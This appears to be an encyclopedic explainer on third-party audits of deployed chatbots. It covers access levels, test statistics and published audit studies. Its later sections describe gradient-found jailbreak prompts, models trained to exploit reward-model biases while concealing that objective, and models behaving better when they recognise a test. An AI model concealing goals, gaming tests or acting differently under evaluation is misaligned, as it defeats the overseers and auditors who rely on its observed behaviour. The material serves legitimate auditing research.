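# Third-party audit access to deployed conversational AI systems

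## What is a third-party audit of a conversational AI system?

A third-party audit of a conversational AI system is an examination of a chatbot, or of a company behind it, by a body that neither built nor deploys the system. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a stated claim or criterion, and reports the result to people who could not easily check for themselves, such as customers, regulators or insurers. Most conversational AI systems now run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives.

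The idea comes from accounting. In 1844 the British Parliament began to require company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors, who otherwise had little way to check on the managers who ran their money. People who rely on a chatbot are in a comparable position. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information helps only to a limited extent, because many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

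### Evidence, criterion and report

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett et al., 2023) defines auditing as "a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence" about an entity's actions or properties, and communicating the results to those concerned. The entity may be an AI system, an organisation, a process or a combination of these. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic et al., 2024) is stricter. It requires criteria definite enough for auditors to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain, and a final determination, such as a pass or a fail. Under this definition, an open-ended list of risks is a risk assessment, not an audit.

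Mökander and colleagues take a less strict view. They separate compliance audits, which compare an entity with a fixed standard, from risk audits, which explore open questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models while standards are unsettled and one model serves many purposes. The disagreement matters less for a single product with a narrow job, since its claims are usually definite enough to test.

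Suppose a broadband company puts a support chatbot on its website, paying an AI company to use the underlying model rather than training its own. The broadband company claims that the chatbot misstates the terms for cancelling a contract in no more than one conversation in a hundred. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit of such a claim as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence would be improbable if the presumption were true.

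Suppose an auditor runs 300 test conversations to check whether the true share of faulty conversations, *p*, is within the company's target of 1%, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly abandoning the initial presumption. If the auditor presumes that the company misses its target, only a test with no errors is enough to reject that presumption, because at *p* = 0.01 the chance of 300 clean conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the auditor presumes that the company meets its target, rejecting that presumption takes at least seven errors, because at *p* = 0.01 the chance of seven or more is about 3%, while the chance of six or more is about 8%. With one to six errors, the auditor cannot reject either presumption, so the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare this choice to legal presumption, and somebody should make it before the testing starts. The calculation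 also assumes that the test conversations resemble those of real customers, which the auditor cannot tell from the test itself.

Other activities produce evidence that an auditor can use but are not themselves audits. Red teamers attack a system to draw out bad outputs or weaknesses. They do so for two different purposes, according to *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation. The search for unforeseen harms calls for a wide range of testers who are free to test as they choose, while a test of a known safeguard may need specialists and a set protocol. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 subject areas and yields a percentage score for truthfulness, but Mökander and colleagues caution that a strong score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised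 field. One broadband company's cancellation terms are an example of such a field. In an internal review, a company's own staff examine its systems, often with excellent access, but the public seldom learns what they found.

Bogen found that people often use auditing, red teaming, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and in a later talk warned that a law based on such loosely defined terms may produce box-ticking and false confidence. There is a sharper dispute over whether testing from the outside counts as an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, describes the news organisation ProPublica's work on a score that predicts reoffending as an influential third-party audit. ProPublica's journalists showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Lam and colleagues value such work but hold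 that an examination without adequate access to the system is not an audit in the conventional sense. Brundage and colleagues also define frontier AI auditing as requiring "deep, secure access to non-public information", where frontier AI means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. This usage seems too narrow for chatbots, because a tester using only the public website can catch the broadband chatbot misquoting its terms, and that is evidence against a claim even if the tester could not see other parts of the system.

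### First, second and third parties

Researchers commonly classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, its contractors carry out second-party audits, and people with no contract with the company carry out third-party audits. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the large accountancy and consulting firms as second-party auditors. Cen and Alur use nearly the same categories but call them internal, external and third-party.

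The labels matter because "third-party" sounds more trustworthy. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, worked as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, when they examined its code. The company funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* records that many researchers signed an open letter objecting when pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit".

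Defining "third party" to exclude anyone under contract to the developer would rule out most auditors who see confidential information. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically share non-public information with outsiders through individually negotiated contracts. Lam and colleagues accept auditors paid by the company, as is normal in financial auditing, provided that rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. A wider definition, covering any body that neither built nor deploys the system, includes both unpaid journalists and paid firms, but it leaves open whether a paid firm is independent enough for anyone to rely on its opinion.

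### What there is to audit, and who controls it

In the broadband example, the AI company is the developer, which trains the model, and the broadband company is the deployer, which offers it to users. The customer uses the deployed system, which consists of the model together with its system prompt, filters, memory, tools and interface.

When a customer asks whether she can leave her contract early, the interface, which the deployer designs, receives her message, and a filter may block it if it looks abusive. The deployer's software then adds the system prompt (standing instructions that customers normally do not see), anything stored in memory from earlier conversations, and perhaps a page from the company's help files. All of this text goes to the model. The developer controls the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its responses. The model produces a reply or calls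 a tool, for example to search the customer's account. Another filter may check the reply before it appears on the screen.

The deployer writes the system prompt, chooses the tools and decides what the memory keeps. The developer and deployer often share control of the filters, since the developer can run its own on all traffic while the deployer adds others. An auditor might also examine both companies' procedures. The developer decides which tests a new version of the model must pass before release, and the deployer decides who may edit the system prompt and how to handle complaints. The division of control varies with the contract and the product.

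Testing the bare model doesn't show how the whole system will behave. If the help page is out of date, the model may summarise it faithfully and the customer will still get the wrong terms. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls may keep the risk low even if the model has worrying tendencies, while a model that refuses harmful requests in an isolated chat may still contribute to harm once software links several tool calls together. They use the term "configuration drift" for changes to prompts, filters, tools or memory that make an audit's findings obsolete even though the model has stayed the same. For this reason, Bogen recommends that auditors disclose which version of a system they examined. Tests of the bare model are still worthwhile because a fault in the model can affect every product built on it, and the broadband company cannot retrain the model to remove it.

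### Kinds of access

The evidence about these parts sits in different places, and often with different companies.

| Access | What the auditor sees | Who can usually grant it | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Deployer for the product, developer for the bare model | Does the chatbot state the cancellation terms correctly when a tester asks? |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model gives to words | Developer | Did the model strongly favour a wrong answer, or was it nearly a tie with the right one? |
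| White-box | The model's weights and internal activations | Developer | Can a small change to the weights bring back behaviour that training had suppressed? |
| Conversation logs | Stored records of real users' exchanges | Deployer, sometimes also the developer | How often did customers receive wrong terms last month? |
| Evaluation data | Prompts, scoring rules, transcripts and results of tests | Whichever company ran the tests | Do the raw results support the accuracy figure that the company published? |
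| Documents | System prompt, design records, policies, incident reports | Each company for its own | Did the system prompt tell the chatbot to discourage cancellations? |
| Staff interviews | Employees' accounts of how work is done | Each company for its own | Who can halt a release after a failed test, and has anyone done so? |

The labels in the first three rows are not fully standard. Brundage and colleagues also count access to the model's architecture and training data as white-box access. Mökander and colleagues, using a typology from earlier work, apply the term even more broadly, to access to a company's facilities, documents and personnel. Readers therefore learn little from the term "white-box audit" unless the auditor lists what the company provided.

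Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have black-box access as a minimum. It reveals no trade secrets, works with any underlying technology, and lets the auditor observe the system's behaviour directly. Evidence about what went into the system is less direct; as they note in their slides, *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, good training data does not preclude harmful outcomes. They concede that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

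Logs, evaluation data and documents let the auditor check a company's own work instead of repeating it. Lam and colleagues call this indirect verification, as opposed to direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification costs less where a company already has a capable internal team, and it spares auditors from having to vouch for the rigour of their own tests. It works only if the evidence exists. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" only for the features of a system and its surrounding processes that make an audit possible. An auditor with full access to the broadband company's systems still cannot check its logs if the company deletes every conversation overnight.

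### From three layers to the whole company

Mökander and colleagues proposed dividing this work into three layers, and later frameworks have drawn on their proposal. Governance auditors examine the model developer's procedures, quality management and allocation of responsibility. Model auditors test the model after its initial training but before anyone adapts it to a particular use. They assess characteristics such as performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how easily an attacker could extract training data. Application auditors examine a product built on the model. They check whether its purpose is lawful and fits the uses the model's developer intended, and they track its effects on users before and after launch.

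Auditors need less access at each successive layer. Governance auditors need free access to the organisation, model auditors need the model and its training data, and application auditors can often work with just black-box access and public documents. Some harms can be identified only at the application layer. For example, what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction, so a model auditor can find bias in the training data but can say little about whether a given product discriminates unlawfully.

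Mökander and colleagues argue that the layers give real assurance only when combined. In the broadband case, a model auditor might report that the model tends to invent figures when a document doesn't provide them. The application auditor would then check whether the broadband company had designed the chatbot to account for that weakness. Records of the chatbot's mistakes would go back to the developer, and a governance auditor would check that the developer had a way to act on them.

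In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues moved the focus from the layers to the developer as a whole. They worry that auditors will make what they call an abstraction error, treating a correct finding about one component as a finding about the company. For example, a developer may have a well-behaved public chatbot but also a riskier model that only its own staff use, or it may protect its public service carefully but leave the model weights open to theft. They therefore propose that auditors examine all of a developer's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it uses it, and its governance, and attach an explicit level of assurance to their conclusions. The risks in scope include emotional dependence on AI and the facilitation of self-harm, which are directly relevant to conversational products.

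This wider scope applies only to developers. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that merely deploy other companies' models. They say that particular deployments will also need separate assessments, and that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if the underlying model or system had also been audited. Mökander and colleagues would have application auditors check that a deployer monitors its product and has a procedure for failures, but they consider full governance audits of deployers too difficult to implement because so many scattered companies build on the same models. Even an excellent audit of the developer could therefore miss a bad instruction in the broadband company's system prompt.

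## How is a deployed chatbot audited from the outside?

Anyone who can open an account can test a finished chatbot, including its hidden instructions and filters, without asking the developer or deployer for anything. A black-box audit does this systematically. The auditor states a claim precisely, chooses the situations to test, runs each conversation several times, scores the replies, estimates the error and reports the result.

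Take a company that runs a companion chatbot and claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 crisis conversations get a harmful reply.

### From the claim to the conversations

As worded, the claim is too vague to test. The auditor has to decide whether a crisis conversation must include an explicit statement of suicidal intent or only a hint, whether omitting a helpline is enough to make a reply harmful, and whether one bad reply among twenty makes the whole conversation a failure. These decisions may affect the result more than anything the auditor does later, so the auditor should write them down before the first test. The same document should specify whether the product is the app or the website, whether the plan is free or paid, which country it is used in, and whether memory is on.

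The auditor next chooses which user situations to test. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, a framework that pairs five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as agreement with a distorted belief or permission for something risky. Each of the 30 pairings is a user profile. Testing all of them covers combinations that an auditor relying on intuition might skip. Across nine AI models, simulated users with OCD drew the least concerning behaviour on average, but the models did worse when these users wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky.

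Single questions are easy to send, but they miss problems that appear later in a conversation. Across SIM-VAIL's 810 conversations, concerning behaviour increased with each conversation's length. A fixed script works badly over many turns because each message has to make sense after the chatbot's last reply, so auditors often have a second language model play the user. In SIM-VAIL, that model receives a profile and instructions to draw out a failure while staying in character. It stops when it judges that it has succeeded, or after ten turns. The 27 clinicians who rated a sample of the exchanges gave them an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism, although nobody had calibrated the simulated users against real patients.

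Because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, the auditor runs each conversation more than once, but must also test new situations. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, sent ten prompts to the model behind Ash, a mental-health chatbot, 100 times each. They reported a pass rate of 87.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85.5% to 89.6%. That is the interval 1,000 unrelated tests would give, but these tests used only ten prompts, and a different ten might well have produced a pass rate outside it.

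### Scoring the replies and estimating the error

Suppose the auditor holds 3,000 independent crisis conversations and finds no harmful reply. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate *u* at which the chance of seeing no failures would be only 5%, so (1 − *u*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 and *u* ≈ 0.0998%, just under the claimed 0.1%. (Three divided by the number of tests is a good approximation.) With three failures, the observed rate would be exactly 1 in 1,000 and the upper bound would rise to about 0.26%, the rate at which the chance of three or fewer failures would be 5%. The auditor could then neither confirm nor refute the claim. Bringing the bound back down to 0.1% would take roughly 7,750 conversations in total, with still only three failures.

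A company can easily fail this test even if its claim is true. If the real failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half of what the claim allows, all 3,000 conversations will contain no failures only 22% of the time. For a fair chance of confirming a true claim, the auditor needs more conversations, or the company's real failure rate needs to be much further below the claimed limit.

The bound also assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose the 3,000 conversations are 100 situations run 30 times each, and outcomes within a situation have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides 3,000 by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 770 independent tests. The bound after a run with no failures is then nearly 0.4%.

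Few auditors can afford to have people read 3,000 long conversations, so they often start with a judge model, a language model that scores replies against written criteria. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would produce about 30 false flags, ten times the three failures expected if the chatbot failed at the highest rate the company claims. People therefore have to read every flagged conversation before counting it as a failure.

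Missed failures are harder to deal with. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful replies, the upper bound after a run with no flags is about 0.125%, which is higher than the claim allows. Reading a random 300 of the unflagged conversations hardly helps, because even if none are harmful, the rate among them all could still be almost 1%. Reviewers can check the judge more efficiently by giving it conversations they already know to be harmful and counting how many it catches.

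Human review has limits too. When Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their judge model's scores with clinicians' scores for the same replies, the correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between clinicians. They conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinician, which seems fair, but clinicians also often disagreed about what was concerning. An auditor should probably have two people read each flagged conversation and publish how often they differed.

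The auditors can then report, for example, that they found no confirmed harmful replies in 3,000 simulated conversations of the listed types, with this app, between these dates. The report should include the prompts, the scoring rules and the number of conversations that failed for technical reasons, so that others can repeat the work.

None of this gives the failure rate among real users. The overall failure rate in a test depends on how often each kind of conversation appears, and the auditor chose that mix. Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.01% of conversations where the user describes the crisis openly and in 1% of those where the user only hints at it. If hints make up 5% of the tests, the overall rate is about 0.06% and the company's claim appears to hold. If they make up 30% of real crisis conversations, the rate among users is about 0.31%, three times what the company claims. Running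 more tests with the same mix would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Adversarial testing can overstate the rate, because a simulated user who pushes for a bad reply will probably get one more often than ordinary users do. Tests can also understate it, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

### What outside tests have found

In May 2024 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur reported that chatbots would help produce election propaganda, and Microsoft promised safeguards for its chatbot, Copilot. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) examined how consistently Copilot blocked election questions. They wrote 50 prompts about the 2024 European Parliament election and 50 about that year's US presidential election, translated them into nine more languages, and had native speakers check the translations. They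 then sent each of the 1,000 prompts twice and counted how often Copilot gave its standard refusal message, which is easy to score because its wording is nearly fixed.

Copilot blocked 93% of English prompts about the European election and 23% of Greek ones. For prompts about the US election, the block rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German. With 50 prompts per language and election, the sampling error is roughly 12 percentage points, far too small to explain these gaps. The researchers also typed a smaller set of 100 queries by hand in five languages. Google's Gemini answered only 2% of the election prompts in this set, while ChatGPT blocked very few.

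Stanusch and colleagues regard strict blocking as the better policy until other safeguards exist. Their counts do not establish that, because a refusal rate doesn't measure how many of the unblocked answers were wrong, and blocking also withholds correct information from voters. The difference between languages is much stronger evidence of a problem, since a safeguard that works mainly in English leaves voters who use other languages without it.

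The simulated-patient audit of Ash used the SIM-VAIL grid, which pairs five vulnerabilities with six intents, and ran each pairing three times, for 90 conversations. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, Ash scored 1.39, against a median of 4.48 for nine general-purpose models. A second judge model, from a different model family, scored Ash at 2.47 and the median at 5.47. Ash did better than the median under both judges, but its own score differed a good deal between them. The median is also a lenient comparison, because the best of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour in the original SIM-VAIL study.

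Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, did this work with academics at New York University and the University of Washington. Three of the five authors are current or former Slingshot employees, a fourth holds advisor shares, and the fifth has received a research grant from the company, so this is not a third-party audit as defined here. The simulations also ran without the safety guardrails that surround the model in the app, which probably made the test harder for Ash and means the scores describe the model, not the deployed system. An independent team could repeat the test because the framework is public, but SIM-VAIL also has declared interests behind it. One of its lead authors works for Microsoft and the other consults for Microsoft. The company's Copilot was not among the nine targets.

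Hull and colleagues also checked a random 1,200 of 7,493 real sessions for crisis messages that the app's classifier had missed and found none. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the whole set could still contain as many as 17 missed sessions, compared with the 76 that the classifier caught. The study had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, for whom a miss would matter most.

Auditors can detect some failures without a judge model and with hardly any statistics. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) examined what data leaves the browser during a chat. Between 6 and 20 May 2026, they tested the websites of 42 platforms, 25 general-purpose and 17 for education, health or legal help. They opened accounts, submitted a generic prompt and a more sensitive one in separate chats, switched between them, and recorded every request the page sent. They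 then searched those requests for their prompts and for the titles the platforms had generated for the conversations.

Twenty-one platforms leaked conversation titles to third-party trackers, and nine leaked prompts word for word. On eight of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked, a single company received both the conversation content and the user's email address. The usual cause was standard advertising and analytics scripts that read the page title, which on a chatbot site often summarises what the user has just asked. Many of the leaks appeared only when the user returned to an earlier chat, so an auditor who sent one prompt and stopped would have missed them.

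One confirmed leak disproves a promise never to share conversations. Finding no leak is weaker evidence that the promise was kept, because Bekos and colleagues used free web accounts from one location in the eastern United States and accepted all tracking. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers concerned during the study, and the legal chatbot TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it.

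### Practical limits

The tracker study had to use the consumer websites. Most automated testing instead uses the API, which lets software send text directly to a model, because it is quicker and cheaper. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts by both routes to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They switched off memory, opened a fresh chat for every prompt, and submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

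Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. The two routes may have led to different versions of the model, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers could not rule this out, and neither can an auditor who relies on the API.

A fixed correction would not make API results match the app, because the direction of the difference varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the ChatGPT app. GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the app. An audit of shopping advice, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), found that the websites cited as sources also differ between the API and the app.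 SIM-VAIL's results come from APIs too, so they are better evidence about models than about the apps that people in distress use.

Testing the app itself is slow. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy the messages by hand. Wang and colleagues automated the browser but limited it to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. At that rate, the 3,000 crisis conversations, with ten user messages each, would take 25 days. Using more accounts is faster, but it may look more like abuse to the company, and a ban could end the audit early.

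A provider's terms may forbid an outside audit. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the terms of nine model providers and found that six either explicitly restrict benchmarking or have clauses about competing products that could cover it. They cite a July 2025 case in which Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under such a clause, with benchmarking reportedly among the concerns. Most auditors, unlike OpenAI, are not competitors, but an uninvited auditor's access depends on the same kind of terms unless the law protects it.

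The system can also change within twenty-five days. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly monitoring of 189 API endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches particular models. Over more than four months, the monitoring detected 37 suspected changes, many of them undisclosed. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 tests of GPT-5 with tests of the same endpoint from August. Harmful behaviour outweighed protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, by about ten to one in August, but protective behaviour predominated by a similar margin in October.

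The model version behind a consumer app is even harder to identify. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version of a model the chatbot was using. The election researchers discovered by chance that, three months after their first tests, Copilot's blocking rate for English prompts about the European election had fallen from 90% to 30%. To catch such changes, an auditor can send a small, fixed set of prompts every day and, if the answers shift, separate the results from before and after the shift. This may show that something changed, though usually not what.

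A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also makes it harder to audit. Auditors normally use new accounts with personalisation switched off, so that one test does not affect the next, but many customers have long conversation histories. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 800 people to paste the same 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but only 35% of those from users' accounts. The models tested are now old, and some of the difference may come from the app itself rather than from memory. Even so, an audit with new accounts mostly shows how the chatbot responds to new customers.

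The most important users for testing the crisis claim may be those who have confided in the chatbot for months. An auditor can build up a long history in a test account, but this takes many more messages and makes the system more likely to change during the test. Recruiting long-standing users to send crisis messages from their own accounts would be more realistic, but it could harm them and would leave false records of a crisis in their chat histories.

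## What does access to the model itself add?

An auditor who finds no harmful reply in 3,000 simulated crisis conversations still knows little about the kinds of conversation nobody thought to simulate. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that more outside testing cannot solve this problem and that auditors need to see inside the model. Much of the later debate about access starts from this paper.

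A chatbot accepts so many possible inputs that black-box auditors, who see only its inputs and outputs, have to guess which inputs matter. They will probably miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a companion chatbot blocks a dangerous message, they may not know whether the model or a filter blocked it. A company that learns what the tests contain can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the chatbot to explain its answers helps little, because the reasons language models give are often not the real ones.

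Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors can examine a system much more thoroughly with white-box access, together with "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, training data and internal test results. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had. When they wrote, in early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had been essentially black-box. They worried that this would become the norm, and that weak audits would lead people to trust systems that did not deserve it.

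### What an auditor can do inside a model

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The weights determine what each layer does to the numbers, and the activations are the numbers that each layer produces for a particular text. The model then scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next and turns these scores into probabilities.

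Access to the probabilities alone, a form of grey-box access, can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering "yes" when a user asks whether it is human. A black-box auditor would have to ask thousands of times to estimate that rate, while an auditor who sees the probabilities can read it from a single query. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this as one reason for auditors to have the probabilities. The reduction is smaller for longer replies, because a chatbot can word the same bad advice in countless ways and the auditor would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

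An auditor with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers, so the company cannot limit the number of queries, change the model during testing or see the test prompts. But the copy does not include the deployer's system prompt, filters and memory, so the auditor would have to obtain or rebuild those to learn how the product behaves.

Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, let the auditor look for information that the model holds but does not express. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can only compare answers to users who present themselves as conservative or liberal, and hope that the comparisons cover enough topics. With activations, the auditor can check whether the two groups can be distinguished inside the model. If they can't, the model probably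 has no basis for treating them differently. If they can, that does not show that the model treats them differently, because it may register a user's politics without acting on them. An auditor can also alter the activations directly and see whether the model misbehaves, which may expose faults that are hard to trigger with prompts.

Gradients measure how much an output would change if the numbers used to compute it changed slightly, so they make searching for prompts that draw harmful replies from a model much faster. If *g* is the gradient of the log-probability of a harmful reply at one position in the prompt, then replacing token *a* with token *b* at that position changes the log-probability by roughly *g* · (*e_b* − *e_a*), where *e_a* and *e_b* are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens. One gradient calculation therefore ranks every possible replacement, and the auditor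 need only try the most promising. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. A person in crisis would not type gibberish either, so these prompts are better evidence about deliberate attackers than about people in crisis. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that prompts built against open models have worked against closed ones such as GPT-4, so outsiders can get part of the benefit without access to the model itself.

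Fine-tuning means training a model further, often on a small number of examples. Safety training can suppress a harmful ability without removing it, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore find out what it could do if its safeguards failed. This matters most if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model or if someone might steal the weights. For a chatbot that users can only talk to, fine-tuning is more useful for assessing the worst case than for estimating how often users get harmful replies.

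### Access compared with queries and computing power

Casper and colleagues listed what access makes possible, but did not measure how much it improves an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the improvement for three tasks. They varied how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a detector the auditor could train.

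The detector is a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and returns a verdict. The researchers trained each probe on cases with known answers and tested it on cases it had not seen. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added scores or probabilities, then the activations of hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

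The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, and measured the probes' mean absolute error, the average distance between each estimated gap and the true one. If two models each have a true gap of 0.15 and the estimates are 0.20 and 0.12, the errors are 0.05 and 0.03, and the mean absolute error is 0.04.

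More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). More access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. The same is true of many claims about chatbots. For example, an auditor checking whether Copilot refuses election questions less often in German than in English needs to ask more questions and doesn't need the weights.

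In the second task, the auditor submits an input and the developer cheats by returning the classifier's answer to a similar input that gets the opposite answer. The measure here is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

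With outputs alone, the probes stayed at about 0.50 however many queries they had, because a yes or no reveals nothing about the input that produced it. Access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added a further 0.05. The resulting average is only about 0.69, although it includes tiny probes and auditors with a single query. A chatbot's written answer reveals much more about the question than a yes or no does, so a company would find this trick harder to play with a chatbot. The company could more easily give the auditor a more cautious version of the model than its customers get, but the experiment did not test this.

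The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model had labelled statements true or false after a system prompt that instructed it either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt, and had to detect whether the reply was a lie.

| What the auditor had | AUROC |
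|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Adding one layer of activations thus raised scores slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The benefit of full access depended heavily on the model. It added 0.08 on Gemma, where probes scored 0.91 from the reply text alone, and 0.21 on Mistral, where they scored 0.78.

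Like a judge model, even a probe that scores 0.98 may flag more honest replies than lies if lies are rare.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and all the data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, where pressure from a harmful request leads a model to pick an answer it would not otherwise give, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which also affects the activations. This is a serious problem for auditors, who rarely have labelled examples of the deception they are looking for.

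The study has other limits. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers trained on synthetic data, and the third covered four models and one benchmark. The scores are lower bounds on what auditors could achieve, because a better-designed probe or a different method might get more from the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also tested access only up to the activations, not gradients, fine-tuning or copies of the weights, so their finding of diminishing returns does not cover several of the techniques on which Casper and colleagues based their case.

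### Hunting for planted faults

Auditing games test whole teams of auditors instead of single detectors. One group plants a fault in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known game. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, which score replies during training in place of human raters. One such bias was giving higher scores to replies with unrequested film recommendations. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

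Four teams investigated, and three found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues cite the game as evidence for deeper access, because a team with the weights and the training data succeeded while the team limited to an API did not. This result is suggestive, but only one team failed, and its skill or luck may have mattered as much as its access. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the training data, which included documents describing the biases the model had learned to exploit.

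Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun of the game in July 2025 with AI agents in place of the human teams. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for interpreting its activations found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

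In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model but did not repeat the contest. They trained the openly available Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents and then taught it to hide its objective. Simple black-box methods failed. In one, the tester gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, in the hope that it will reveal more. With the original model, 1.2% of samples produced this way revealed something about the biases, compared with almost none from the new one.

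The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model exploited a bias, but it also responded to text about chemistry and technology, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have led a team to the answer. The replication therefore supports the finding that black-box testing can fail, but it doesn't establish that examining the model's internals would have succeeded.

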